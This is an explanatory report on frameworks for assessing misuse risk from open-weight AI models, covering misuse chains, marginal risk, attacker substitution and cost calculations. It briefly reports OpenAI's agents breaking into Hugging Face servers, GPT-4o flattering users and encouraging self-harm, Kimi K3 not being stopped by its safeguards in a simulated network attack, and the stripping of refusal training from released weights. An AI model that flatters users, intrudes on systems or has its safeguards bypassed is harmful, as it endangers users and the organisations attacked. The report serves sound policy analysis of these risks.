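# Risk assessment frameworks for open-weight AI models: choosing where to intervene against misuse

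## Open weights and the chain from model to harm

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. The weights, also called parameters, are the billions of numbers that a developer adjusts during training, and they hold what the model has learned. Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI and DeepSeek publish the weights of their leading models, and OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind publish the weights of some of theirs. Anthropic's Claude is a closed model, which means that Anthropic keeps the weights to itself and customers send requests to a service the company controls.

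Publishing a model's weights makes it harder to prevent misuse, the intentional use of AI to cause harm. A company can close the account of a customer it catches planning a crime with its closed model, but it cannot cut off someone running a downloaded copy of an open-weight model on their own computer. Researchers and governments have therefore developed risk assessment frameworks that trace the steps from a model to a harm and identify intervention points, where someone could still make the harm less likely or less severe. Some frameworks also assess marginal risk, which is any risk a release adds to what closed models and existing tools already make possible.

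### What publishing the weights changes

"Open weight" is a weaker standard than "open source". Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, require only that the weights be widely available. The developer may keep the code and training data private and may attach conditions to use. For a model to count as open source, the Open Source Initiative, a body that designates software licences as open source, also requires a recipe for the training data. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, counted 16 notable open releases in September 2026, none of which supplied such a recipe, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Everyday usage is looser. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* treats public source code as enough to make a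 model open source, and therefore counts Moonshot's Kimi models as both open weight and open source.

Kimi K3 is a good example of an open-weight release. Moonshot announced the model on 16 July 2026 and put the weights online on 27 July (Sharma, 2026, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*). It has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot described it as the largest open-weight model in the world (The Indian Express, *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world's largest open-weight AI model*). The licence requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot. Terms like these matter to companies that can be sued, but criminals can ignore them.

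Kapoor and colleagues identify five properties that set open models apart:

- **Broader access.** Developers struggle to enforce limits on who may have the weights. Meta offered its first LLaMA model in 2023 only to researchers who asked for it, and the weights leaked online a week later. Lack of expertise or computing power may still keep some people from using a model they can download.
- **Greater customisation.** Users can compress a model to run on cheaper machines or fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples of their own. They can also train away its refusals, and experiments on released weights have measured how easily.
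- **Local use.** A hospital or bank can run the model on its own hardware and never send confidential data to the developer.
- **Irreversibility.** The developer and the sites that distribute the weights can stop new downloads. They cannot delete existing copies, which users can pass to one another directly.
- **Weak monitoring.** By default the developer sees nothing of what people do with the model, whether they run it at home, on rented cloud computers or through a company that specialises in hosting models.

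The properties that make open models risky also produce their benefits, so few frameworks recommend banning them outright. Customisation in particular helps defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate. The safeguards on leading closed models had misclassified its reverse engineering as an attack, CBS News reports.

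### Five steps from a model to a harm

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the route from a model to a harm into development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. Its running example is spear phishing, in which a criminal sends deceptive messages written for a particular victim.

At the development step, a company trains a general-purpose model that can write convincing email. Hardly anyone but the developer can intervene at this point. It can leave out a dangerous capability, train the model to refuse harmful requests, or make the model's output easier to recognise as machine-written.

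Diffusion is the step at which the model reaches its users. The developer chooses whether to publish the weights, offer the model only through its own service, or widen access in stages. If the developer publishes the weights, a hosting site can still decline to carry the files, and a cloud provider can decline to rent computers to a customer it distrusts.

The next step is use, when a criminal has the model write phishing messages to the staff of an arms manufacturer. The criminal needs names and contact details, which the manufacturer could make harder to find. Bernardi and colleagues describe this generally as limiting access to key resources. For a biological weapon, those resources include laboratory materials, and suppliers could restrict access to them. Police and courts also belong at this step, because punishment helps prevent crime mainly by deterring people from attempting it.

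The initial harm occurs when an employee falls for a phishing message and the criminal gets into the company's files. At this stage, the company has most of the responsibility. It can train staff to spot phishing, install tools that flag suspicious messages, and restrict its most sensitive files to a few people who need a colleague's approval to open them.

Finally, the criminal sells the files to a foreign state, which copies a weapon or learns its weaknesses, and people die as a result. Some options remain even at this stage, the impact. The manufacturer could have planted false documents among the real ones. Documents are also often of limited use without unwritten know-how, so the manufacturer's government could give employees who have it less reason to work for the buyer.

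Measures at the first two steps are capability interventions, which change what a model can do or who can obtain it. Measures at the last three are adaptation, which reduces harm while taking the spread of the capability as given. The distinction matters for open weights because adaptation can work regardless of which model an attacker uses. A rule that two people must approve access to a sensitive file works equally well against an attacker with Kimi K3, an attacker with Claude and a dishonest employee with no AI at all. Adaptation also avoids restricting legitimate users' models. Removing virology knowledge from a model may hinder a terrorist, but it also hinders students and medical researchers.

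The five steps are a simplification. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that any real case has a huge number of causal steps, which an analyst could sort in several equally valid ways. They suggest choosing one use, harm or impact first and working out the other steps from there.

### Which measures disappear and which remain

Developers of closed models rely heavily on controls that operate while the model runs on computers they oversee. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. According to CBS News, Anthropic banned and reported the accounts and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) give an example of recall in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. After an update in April 2025, outside testers found that OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered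 users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. OpenAI could not recall its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in this way, and people were downloading that model more than three million times a month.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for dangerous capabilities. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the loss of these controls as permanent. The table shows what happens to each kind of measure.

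| Measure | Who can take it | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Account bans and identity checks | Developer | Lost for downloaded copies; a hosting company can still apply them to its own customers |
| Monitoring of use | Developer | Lost for private copies; a hosting company may still see some use |
| Filters on requests and answers | Developer | Anyone running the model can switch them off; a hosting company can keep them on |
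| Recall and repair | Developer | Lost for existing copies; hosting sites can stop new downloads |
| Training the model to refuse | Developer | Remains in the weights, but users can often reverse it |
| Removing dangerous material from training data | Developer | Remains in the weights; the developer must do it before release |
| Testing and staged release | Developer | Useful only before full publication |
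| Control of materials, threat of punishment | Suppliers, police | Unchanged |
| Defence and recovery | Targets, governments | Unchanged |

The entries about hosting companies deserve more attention than they usually get. Account bans, monitoring and filters fail against an attacker who owns the computers needed to run a model, but few people own enough to run the largest ones. Kimi K3's files take up about 1.56 terabytes, and the configuration Mozilla lists for running it needs 64 or more specialised chips. Mozilla describes the model as open but not runnable by most who hold it. People without the hardware must rent it, and a company that specialises in hosting models knows which models its customers use. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that developers could arrange some monitoring with such hosts.

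This is only partly reassuring, because an attacker can choose a weaker model that fits on a single machine, and weaker models are improving. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips trail the most capable models by a year or less.

### How far open models trail closed ones

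If a dangerous capability appears first in a closed model, the developer's controls can delay misuse until an open model catches up. AISI treats this interval as time for defenders to prepare. Its length is now one of the more important numbers in the subject, and even estimates from early 2026 are out of date.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), published on 3 December, gives the most recent estimate of the lag between open and closed models. For each open model, Raschka counts the days between the first time a publicly available closed model reached the same score on a combined index of benchmarks and the release of the open model's weights. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at release. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. No better open model was available by 3 December, so that lag had grown to 93 days. The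 leading American open model, Amazon's Ergo, trailed by 177 days. These figures are not far from the average lag of four months that Epoch AI calculated in May with a different index.

So the general lag is about three months, measured only against closed models that the public can use. Their developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

For hacking, the lag seems to be longer. Before Kimi K3's weights were released, AISI tested two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and put the lag at 4 to 7 months. It had measured 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated 6 to 7 months, with GLM-5.3 as the strongest open model. None of these estimates covers Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose overall rank may be a poor guide to its hacking ability. Moonshot removed cyber-related material from the model's training, according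 to Mint's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills*. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81 percent, modestly below the 90.5 percent scored by a version trained without such precautions.

A gap of a few months between models can also mean a wide difference in what they can do. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model on a simulated corporate network. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the strongest American models reached 28.5. In a separate test on 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choosing, the most serious outcome. The strongest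 models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

Still, Kimi K3 finished the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that it can attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it a way in. The phishing message in Bernardi and colleagues' example provides that way in. The simulation had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so succeeding against a well-defended company would be much harder.

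### Three harms that follow different routes

The debate on misuse of open models centers on computer intrusion, biological weapons and nonconsensual sexual imagery, and the chain from model to harm differs for each.

Intrusion is the case where the target can do the most to prevent harm. An attacker using a model's output still has to get past the network, its software and its staff to do damage, and the owner can strengthen all three in advance without knowing which model the attacker will use.

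Much of the difficulty of making a biological weapon lies in acquiring materials and carrying out laboratory work, which someone with instructions from a model must still do. These steps give suppliers a chance to intervene and give police more to detect. The possible impact is also far larger than in most cases of intrusion or imagery, so a government may reasonably want protection at several steps even if it thinks an attempt is unlikely. In 2024, Bernardi and colleagues described the risk that models would enable bioterrorists as hypothesised.

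By contrast, they described sexual imagery as a harm that open-weight models had already caused. It includes fabricated pictures of real adults and abuse material depicting children. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The chain from model to harm is very short here because the offender needs no laboratory or access to a guarded network, and the person depicted has no equivalent of a phishing filter. Making the image may already be the first harm, so the main obstacles beforehand are the developer, the sites that host modified models and the threat of punishment. Once the image exists, the remaining task is to limit its spread.

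## Frameworks that compare points along the chain

A defender who has traced the steps from a model to a harm still has to decide which steps to spend money on. The main frameworks for this decision group possible measures by when they act or who could take them. None of the frameworks includes costs, so the defender has to work out separately where intervening is cheapest. That calculation is easy unless attackers change their plans in response to the intervention.

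### The Misuse Chain

*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) uses the term "Misuse Chain" for the process by which misuse leads to harm. It divides measures against misuse into those that modify capabilities, those that mitigate harm and those that respond to harm afterwards.

Measures that modify capabilities restrict what an attacker needs beforehand, including the model, the computers that run it, and things unrelated to AI, such as the ingredients of a toxin or social media accounts that look authentic. Some of these measures are not meant to prevent misuse. For example, if a developer marks its model's images as machine-made, an offender can still make them, but platforms and police will recognise them more easily.

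Mitigation begins once the misuse is under way, but it can still reduce harm that depends on people seeing or believing the content. A platform can label a fabricated picture or slow its spread, and a mail filter can remove a fraudulent message before it deceives anyone.

The last stage is the response, when courts punish offenders, companies compensate victims, and officials strengthen rules that were too weak. In 2019 a Harvard student used GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to submit 1,001 comments on Idaho's Medicaid programme. Partly because of this, the US government's portal for public comments now has tests to screen out automated submissions. This stage also includes rules about who bears a loss. For example, American cardholders can dispute unauthorised charges above $50, which gives banks a reason to invest in preventing fraud.

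Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer to intervene late in the chain, because defenders know more by then. A question about how to break into a particular network could come from a criminal or from the network's own security staff, and the model's developer often cannot tell which. Restrictions on capabilities therefore tend to affect legitimate users too. Someone who sees the resulting phishing email has much better evidence of intent.

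They name three conditions that strengthen the case for restricting capabilities anyway:

- **Later measures do not work well enough.** States try to limit who can obtain nuclear weapons because nobody can reliably defend against one.
- **The harm is large.** It may be large compared with the benefits, as with an app that removes the clothes from photographs of real people. It may also be large in absolute terms. Drug-discovery software does a great deal of good, but a new chemical weapon would be bad enough to justify spending heavily on a precise restriction.
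- **The restriction barely affects legitimate use.** Marking images as machine-made costs ordinary users almost nothing.

The paper's abstract joins these conditions with "and", which suggests that all of them must hold, while the longer discussion treats each as a factor that makes a restriction easier to justify. The second reading fits the paper's cases better.

One of those cases is the use of drug-discovery software to design toxins. In 2021 two researchers used such a program to search for poisons, and within hours it had listed more than 40,000 candidate molecules on an ordinary laptop. Anderljung and Hazell favour restricting these tools because the harm could be severe and defenders can do little once someone has released a toxin. But the researchers had built the program from public data and software, so someone refused access to one tool could build another. Anderljung and Hazell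 reply that reducing the number of people able to do this is still worthwhile, though they think controls on chemical suppliers probably matter more.

Phishing is different because a phishing email can look much like a marketing email, so a model trained to refuse one will often refuse the other. For phishing, they see restrictions on the model mainly as a way to help later defences, for instance by making its text easier to identify.

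Most of the precise restrictions in these frameworks, such as granting exceptions to scientists who have a good reason, work only if the developer controls access to the model. A developer who publishes the weights gives up that control, which makes it harder to stop misusers without also restricting everyone else.

### Weighing prevented harm against lost use

Nearly every measure against misuse also hinders some legitimate use. Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and propose a formula for it:

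Misuse-Use Tradeoff = Value Ratio × Targetedness Ratio

Value Ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

Targetedness Ratio = (% of misuses caught ÷ % of uses caught by mistake) × (average effect on a caught misuse ÷ average effect on a caught use)

The Value Ratio is the total harm from misuse divided by the total value of legitimate use before anyone intervenes. The Targetedness Ratio has two parts, accuracy and effect. Accuracy is how much more often a measure catches a misuse than a legitimate use. Effect is what the measure does to the cases it catches, such as blocking a request or only slowing it down. Multiplying the two ratios gives the harm prevented divided by the legitimate value lost, so a score above 1 means that the harm prevented is greater than the value lost.

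In the text, Anderljung and Hazell define the Targetedness Ratio as the percentage fall in use value divided by the percentage fall in harm, which is the inverse of their equation. Under that definition, a more precise filter would get a lower score. They must have meant the equation, because they later describe a measure with little effect on legitimate use as having a high Targetedness Ratio.

As an invented example, suppose a model receives a million legitimate requests worth $1 each and 1,000 misuses that do $500 of harm each. The Value Ratio is 0.5. The developer runs the model on its own computers behind a filter that blocks 80 percent of misuses and 1 percent of legitimate requests. The Targetedness Ratio is 80, so the score is 40. The filter prevents $400,000 of harm and destroys $10,000 of value. It prevents more harm than it destroys value, even though it blocks 10,000 legitimate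 requests to stop 800 misuses, because each misuse does 500 times as much harm as a legitimate request does good.

Now suppose the developer publishes the weights along with the same filter. If ordinary users keep the filter but 95 percent of the misusers it would have caught remove it, the filter stops 40 misuses instead of 800, and the score falls from 40 to 2.

The formula leaves out the cost of carrying out the measure, although Anderljung and Hazell mention that interventions may require significant funds. If the filter in the example costs $15,000 to build and maintain, the hosted version produces a net gain of $375,000. The published version prevents $20,000 of harm, but it destroys $10,000 of value and costs $15,000, so it produces a net loss of $5,000 even though its score of 2 seems to favour the filter.

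A ratio can also be high when a measure achieves little. Legitimate users may find the filter annoying and remove it too. If 95 percent of those it affects do so, the lost value drops to $500 and the score rises back to 40, though the filter still prevents only $20,000 of harm. Subtracting the lost value and the cost from the harm prevented is a safer way to compare measures than using a ratio.

The 95 percent figure is the weak point of the example, because it depends on who the misusers are. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) separates sophisticated adversaries, who can remove a safeguard, from opportunists, who mostly leave it in place. In Commey's model, a removable safeguard is worth including if the opportunistic misuse it deters outweighs the legitimate defensive work it obstructs, after accounting for other benefits and irreversible losses.

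An opportunist does not need the skill to remove a safeguard if someone else has already done it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that one professional team can strip a model's safeguards and release the altered copy for ordinary users to download. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) reports that such versions of popular open models are already widely available. The share of misusers who escape a safeguard may therefore start low and rise in the months after a release.

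### Avoidance, defence and remedy

Bernardi and colleagues name three kinds of adaptation, one for each of the last three of their five steps. Avoidance reduces the amount of harmful use. Defence reduces the initial harm when harmful use occurs. Remedy reduces the wider impact once the initial harm has occurred.

A terrorist group might use AI to attack a power grid. Avoidance measures include agreements between governments to track down and prosecute such groups. Grid operators can defend themselves by using AI to find and repair flaws in their software, and by warning one another about attacks. Remedies include backup power for hospitals, rehearsed plans for restarting the grid and compensation for people who suffer losses.

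Avoidance can work by denial, which makes the act harder, or by punishment, which makes it more costly to the person who commits it. Punishment takes place after the crime, but Bernardi and colleagues still count it as avoidance because the threat has its effect beforehand. Anderljung and Hazell count it as a response. The two frameworks disagree about other measures too:

| Measure | Anderljung and Hazell | Bernardi and colleagues |
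|---|---|---|
| Removing dangerous material from training data | Modify capabilities | Capability intervention |
| Restricting laboratory materials | Modify capabilities | Avoidance |
| Filtering out phishing emails at the target | Mitigate harm | Defence |
| Prosecuting offenders | Respond | Avoidance |
| Compensating victims | Respond | Remedy |

The disagreement about laboratory materials matters most for open-weight models. Anderljung and Hazell group controls on the model with controls on everything else an attacker needs, while Bernardi and colleagues separate the two. Publishing the weights weakens only the controls on the model, so the separation is more useful for deciding what to do about a model that anyone can already download.

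Neither framework ranks its measures. Bernardi and colleagues offer their list of adaptations as an aid to brainstorming and explicitly make no claim about the adaptations' merits. They do recommend a cycle of assessing risks, evaluating possible responses (including their cost-effectiveness and their impact on beneficial activity), carrying out the chosen ones, and measuring the results. They define resilience as a society's capacity to keep this cycle going.

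Later work has tried to make resilience measurable. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) first defines an outcome, such as resilience to a particular forecast shock, then identifies the capacities that might influence it. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes current efforts to build resilience to AI as "uneven and largely untested".

### Who is in a position to act

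*Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, by Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, maps who is involved in an open model. They wrote it for the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that had held a workshop with the software-hosting company GitHub in April 2024. Its map, called a value chain, runs from the companies that supply computing power and data, through the developer, to the sites that host the model. Next are the adapters, who fine-tune the model, then the builders of applications, the platforms that distribute applications and content, and the users.

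Sexual imagery made without consent shows why the map is helpful. The developer can screen the training data, and both the developer and adapters can add filters. Hosting sites can take down models tailored to produce such images. Application builders can detect the images and let people report them, and social media platforms can limit their spread. A single company often fills several of these roles for a closed model, so it is clearer who should act. When the model is open, each organisation may assume that another is dealing with the problem.

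Srikumar and colleagues list 15 measures: ten to prevent misuse, two to detect it and three to respond to it. For each measure, they name the actors with primary responsibility from among developers, adapters, hosting services and application builders. These assignments are what the workshop's participants initially agreed on, and nobody had tested whether the measures work when those actors take them.

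The paper discusses obvious weaknesses in several of the measures. A licence that forbids harmful use is hard to enforce once copies of the model are circulating, and strict terms may drive users towards models with looser ones. If a hosting site reviewed each model's documentation before accepting the model, it would slow down developers who update their models often, and it might become less like a neutral platform and more like a publisher.

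Srikumar and colleagues warn that the chain is not really linear. An adapter may fine-tune a model many times or not at all, and a hosting service that also runs models for its customers can monitor use much as an application builder can. When assigning responsibility, what an organisation can see and control therefore matters more than its position in the chain.

The map's larger gap is that it covers only the supply of AI, which leaves out companies that receive phishing emails and laboratory suppliers. Srikumar and colleagues partly recognise this by distinguishing reckless use, which product-safety rules can address, from deliberate misuse, which they say may require investment in public safety and preparedness.

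Tse and colleagues developed their framework jointly for the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese model developer Z.AI. They say that publishing weights generally moves some of the burden upstream, into choices the developer makes before and during training, and the rest outward, to the other organisations around the model.

### What "the cheapest point" means

The stages of a chain become easier to compare when an analyst attaches numbers to them. In its simplest form:

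Expected harm = attempts × probability of success at each step × loss from a successful attack

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that criminals make 100 attempts a year to steal valuable files from a group of companies. They find a workable target in half of the attempts. In 20 percent of those, they get into the target's network, and in 10 percent of those break-ins, they steal the files. Each theft costs $10 million. On average one attempt in 100 succeeds, so the expected harm is $10 million a year.

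Halving any one of these factors saves $5 million, whether police deter half of the attempts, staff fall for half as many phishing emails, or the companies halve the damage from each theft. The measures should therefore be compared by their total burden, which includes both the money spent and any legitimate activity prevented. The best step to target is the one where a given reduction in harm imposes the smallest burden.

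Whether a measure is worth its price depends on which others are already in place. Suppose that stricter access to files would halve the last probability for $1 million, and extra policing would halve the number of attempts for $4 million. Each is worth buying by itself. But once the companies have restricted access to the files, expected harm falls from $10 million to $5 million, and the policing would save only $2.5 million, less than its $4 million cost.

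The steps are symmetric for proportional changes, but a reduction of a given number of percentage points saves more where the probability is already low. Cutting the last probability from 10 percent to 5 halves it and saves $5 million, while cutting the first from 50 percent to 45 saves $1 million. This is one reason to look for bottlenecks, where attackers already struggle. Google DeepMind has analysed cyberattacks in this way. One bottleneck in the spam trade was the handful of banks that processed its payments. However, lowering an already low probability may cost more per point.

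Suppose a new AI model writes phishing emails so convincing that attackers get into networks 80 percent of the time instead of 20. Expected harm rises to $40 million, and halving the probability of the last step now saves $20 million instead of $5 million, even though the last step itself hasn't changed. An $8 million file-access system that achieves this would previously have cost more than it saved, but is now well worth buying.

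The choice of where to intervene still depends on price, although people often assume that defenders should concentrate on the step that AI has made easier. Halving the 80 percent also saves $20 million, the same as halving the 10 percent. AI may even have made the easier step more expensive to defend, because staff training works less well against better emails.

Multiplying the average success rates of the steps gives too low an estimate when the same attackers tend to succeed at all of them. Suppose that half of all attackers are skilled and pass each of two steps 90 percent of the time, while the other half are novices and pass each step 10 percent of the time. The average success rate at each step is 50 percent, and multiplying the two rates gives an estimate that 25 percent of attackers pass both. The actual figure is 41 percent, because 90 percent of those who pass the first step are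 skilled. The correct rate to use for the second step is the success rate among attackers who passed the first, which is 82 percent.

In the example, a safeguard that stopped every novice would halve the number of attempts but reduce successful attacks by only about 1 percent. If a model raised novices' success rate to the skilled group's 90 percent, the same safeguard would halve successful attacks. Stopping novices therefore matters much more when the model gives them a skill they previously lacked.

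*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) recommends representing such connections with an attack tree, a branching diagram of the possible routes and outcomes. The analyst weights each final outcome by the joint probability of everything that leads to it. Separate attacks can also be connected, since passwords stolen in one may be used to carry out another.

Security analysts debated this before it came up in AI. The US Department of Homeland Security used methods based on the formula "risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence" to decide which infrastructure to protect from terrorists. In *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, Cox (2008) argued that such methods have limitations that could undermine their use for allocating resources. The most serious limitation for AI misuse is that these methods don't adequately account for how attackers react to defenses.

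### When attackers switch

Substitution occurs when an attacker switches to another model, tool or method because one route has become harder. The companies in the earlier example face $40 million of expected harm from AI-written phishing. They install filters that cut the attackers' chance of getting in from 80 percent to 40, and expect to save $20 million. But the attackers switch to buying stolen passwords, which get them in 60 percent of the time, so expected harm falls only to $30 million. Halving the chance that an intruder reaches the files would have saved the full $20 million, because both routes pass through that step. A defence on a shared step can therefore be the better purchase even if it costs considerably more.

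Restricting a single model is especially vulnerable to attackers switching to another one. Suppose the restricted model got attackers into networks 80 percent of the time and another model gets them in 70 percent of the time. Even if the restriction works perfectly, expected harm falls only from $40 million to $35 million. An analyst who overlooked the second model would have predicted a return to $10 million.

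Rescorla argues that restricting new open models will not stop criminals from using AI, because capable ones already exist and nobody can recall them, and that defenders should therefore focus downstream. For biological and chemical weapons, that means controlling ingredients and detecting attempts to buy them. For hacking, it means protecting hospitals, utilities and widely used open-source software first.

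The argument is strong for anything that existing models already do well, such as writing a phishing email. It is weaker for tasks that only the newest models can manage, because an older model is a poor substitute. Commey makes this distinction by asking whether a substitute is adequate for a specified capability. For example, a model that can find flaws in software may be unable to carry out a whole intrusion by itself. Restricting a new model could therefore help against one kind of misuse even if it is pointless against another.

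Commey also models how parallel routes to a capability combine. An adversary who cannot get a particular AI model might steal its weights, train another model on its answers, buy access through an intermediary or wait for a foreign competitor to release something similar. Commey assumes that each route has a constant yearly rate of success and that the adversary gains the capability as soon as any route succeeds. If the routes are independent, the overall rate is the sum of the individual rates.

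The first closures therefore achieve little. Suppose an adversary has three routes, each with a rate of 0.5 a year. The average wait for the capability is eight months. Closing one route lengthens it to a year, and closing a second lengthens it to two years. The defender must close all three to prevent the adversary from ever getting the capability. A defender who can afford to close only one of many routes may do better spending the money elsewhere.

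Restrictions delay defenders as well as attackers. Under Commey's illustrative rates, sophisticated adversaries would wait an average of about 1.05 years for an adequate substitute, and defenders without privileged access about 1.43 years. After one year of restriction, roughly 61 percent of these adversaries and 50 percent of these defenders would have a substitute. Almost no opportunists would, because they have few other ways to get one, so the restriction affects them most.

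These rates are assumptions, and other values can reverse the conclusion. If defenders find substitutes much faster than adversaries do, releasing a model can give adversaries several times as much additional capability as it gives defenders. An average delay is therefore of little use without information about who is delayed.

An attacker can also gather information before choosing a route. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) gives an example in which a terrorist chooses between two plans. Plan A has a 30 percent chance of success and plan B has a 60 percent chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can spend the whole budget to defend against one plan, cutting the deaths if that plan succeeds to 100,000, or split it between both, cutting the deaths if either plan succeeds to 200,000.

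If the terrorist knows no more than the defender, plan B is the terrorist's obvious choice. Concentrating the defense budget on B then saves an expected 540,000 lives, against 480,000 from splitting it between A and B. But if the terrorist can find out beforehand whether B would work, the terrorist uses B only if it would, which has a 60 percent chance. Otherwise the terrorist turns to A, which succeeds 30 percent of the time. Concentrating on B still saves an expected 540,000 lives, but splitting the budget now saves 576,000. The better defense changes because the terrorist has more information, even though the defender's estimates of success are correct in both cases.

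Brown and Cox recommend that when defenders do not know what an attacker might learn, they list the plausible possibilities and choose the defence whose worst expected result is least bad. They also note that publishing a ranking of likely attacks can make the ranking false, because attackers may avoid the attacks at the top. For open-weight models, this advice counts against spending the whole budget on the step that currently looks cheapest, especially when attackers can download the model and test their plans in private.

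The evidence on how much switching happens comes from older kinds of crime and is mixed. The University of Alabama's *For Terrorists, It's All About Resources* describes research by the economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler on the metal detectors that American airports installed in 1973. Hijackings fell sharply, but Enders found a one-for-one switch to other complicated operations such as kidnappings. The number of terrorist incidents did not change.

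Ordinary criminals seem less persistent. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that made particular crimes harder to commit. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*, these evaluations checked 572 times whether crime had moved to another place, time, target, method or offence. They found that it had in 26 percent of the checks, and that crime had fallen beyond what the project targeted in 27 percent. In 13 studies with enough data to compare the amounts, the crime that moved to other places was on average smaller than the reduction the project had achieved.

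Switching may be more common than these figures suggest, since some offenders move to places or crimes that researchers do not observe. Even so, the review is good evidence that some blocked attackers give up instead of finding another way. The simple formula can therefore understate the value of a defence. If halving the success rate in the original example also persuaded a fifth of the criminals to stop trying, expected harm would fall from $10 million to $4 million instead of $5 million.

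According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, switching depends on how motivated the offender is, how familiar the alternatives are, and how many opportunities are nearby. By these standards, moving from one AI model to another should be very common. The second model may be free to download, and it responds to much the same instructions as the first. Moving from phishing to bribing an employee takes different skills and carries different risks, so fewer attackers should manage it. Terrorist groups and career criminals will try harder to switch than someone who misused a model on impulse.

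Attackers can also switch targets. If one company improves its security and attackers move on to its neighbour, the company has made a sound investment but society may have gained nothing. Guerette and Bowers' review found target switching in 33 percent of the checks for it. A measure that protects every possible victim at once, such as repairing a flaw in software they all use, avoids this problem, but no single victim has much reason to pay for it. This is one argument for public funding.

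### When defences fail together

Defenders often use several measures because any single one can fail. Suppose an email filter and a network alarm each stop 90 percent of attacks. If their failures are independent, 1 percent of attacks get past both. If every attack that gets past the filter also gets past the alarm, 10 percent get through and the alarm adds nothing. If half of the attacks that get past the filter also get past the alarm, 5 percent get through, five times as many as if the failures were independent.

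Open-weight models can make shared failures more likely. Tse and colleagues note that a large share of other companies' products may be built on a few open models, so that one flaw spreads to all of them. If the filter and the alarm both run on the same open model, an email that gets past one is more likely to get past the other. A corrected version from the developer helps only the companies that install it.

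A defender comparing options for a second layer of protection needs to know how many of the attacks that get past the first layer each option would stop. If the first layer is an email filter, a slightly better filter may stop few of them, even if it performs well in its own tests. A rule that two people must approve access to sensitive files may stop many more, because an email that fools the filter doesn't supply the second approval.

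## Frameworks that decide whether to release: marginal risk and thresholds

A developer cannot take back published weights the way a company can replace an email filter, so researchers have written separate frameworks for the release decision. Some estimate marginal risk, the harm a release would add beyond what people can already do. Others set a threshold, a level of risk or capability above which a developer should not publish. A developer needs both, because estimating the added harm does not determine how much is acceptable.

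### Six steps for measuring what a release adds

Kapoor and colleagues adapted their marginal risk framework from threat modelling, the computer security practice of working out who might attack a system and how. The framework has six steps, which an analyst works through for one misuse at a time. One of their two worked examples is altering pictures to make sexual images of real people without their consent.

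1. **Identify the threat.** The analyst names the misuse, the people likely to commit it and their resources. Here they are individuals, or groups on platforms such as Reddit and Telegram, who make images of people they know and of public figures.
2. **Describe the existing risk.** People made such images with Photoshop long before open models existed, and later with face-swapping programs. A single Telegram bot using these older techniques produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women.
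3. **Describe the existing defences.** The software runs on ordinary consumer devices and has spread widely, so open-source communities cannot do much by discouraging this use. Social media platforms can slow the spread of the images, and a nonprofit called Stop NCII coordinates the removal of known ones.
4. **Look for evidence of marginal risk.** An offender can fine-tune an open model to depict a particular person. Once someone shares the tuned model, people without any expertise can use it much more easily than Photoshop. Developers of closed image models can enforce rules against this, and several real incidents have involved open ones.
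5. **Judge how easily defenders could respond.** Many image models run on a phone or laptop, so stopping their spread is generally not feasible. Acting against models tailored to make these images is feasible, and so is acting against the distribution of the images.
6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** Better safeguards in future models would not affect the models already in circulation, and offenders could move to small or encrypted platforms.

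Kapoor and colleagues conclude that open models add considerable risk here and that defence looks hard. They reach the opposite conclusion about their other example, the automated search for software flaws. They knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models for this. Attackers already had tools for it, and defenders could use the same models with better access to their own systems.

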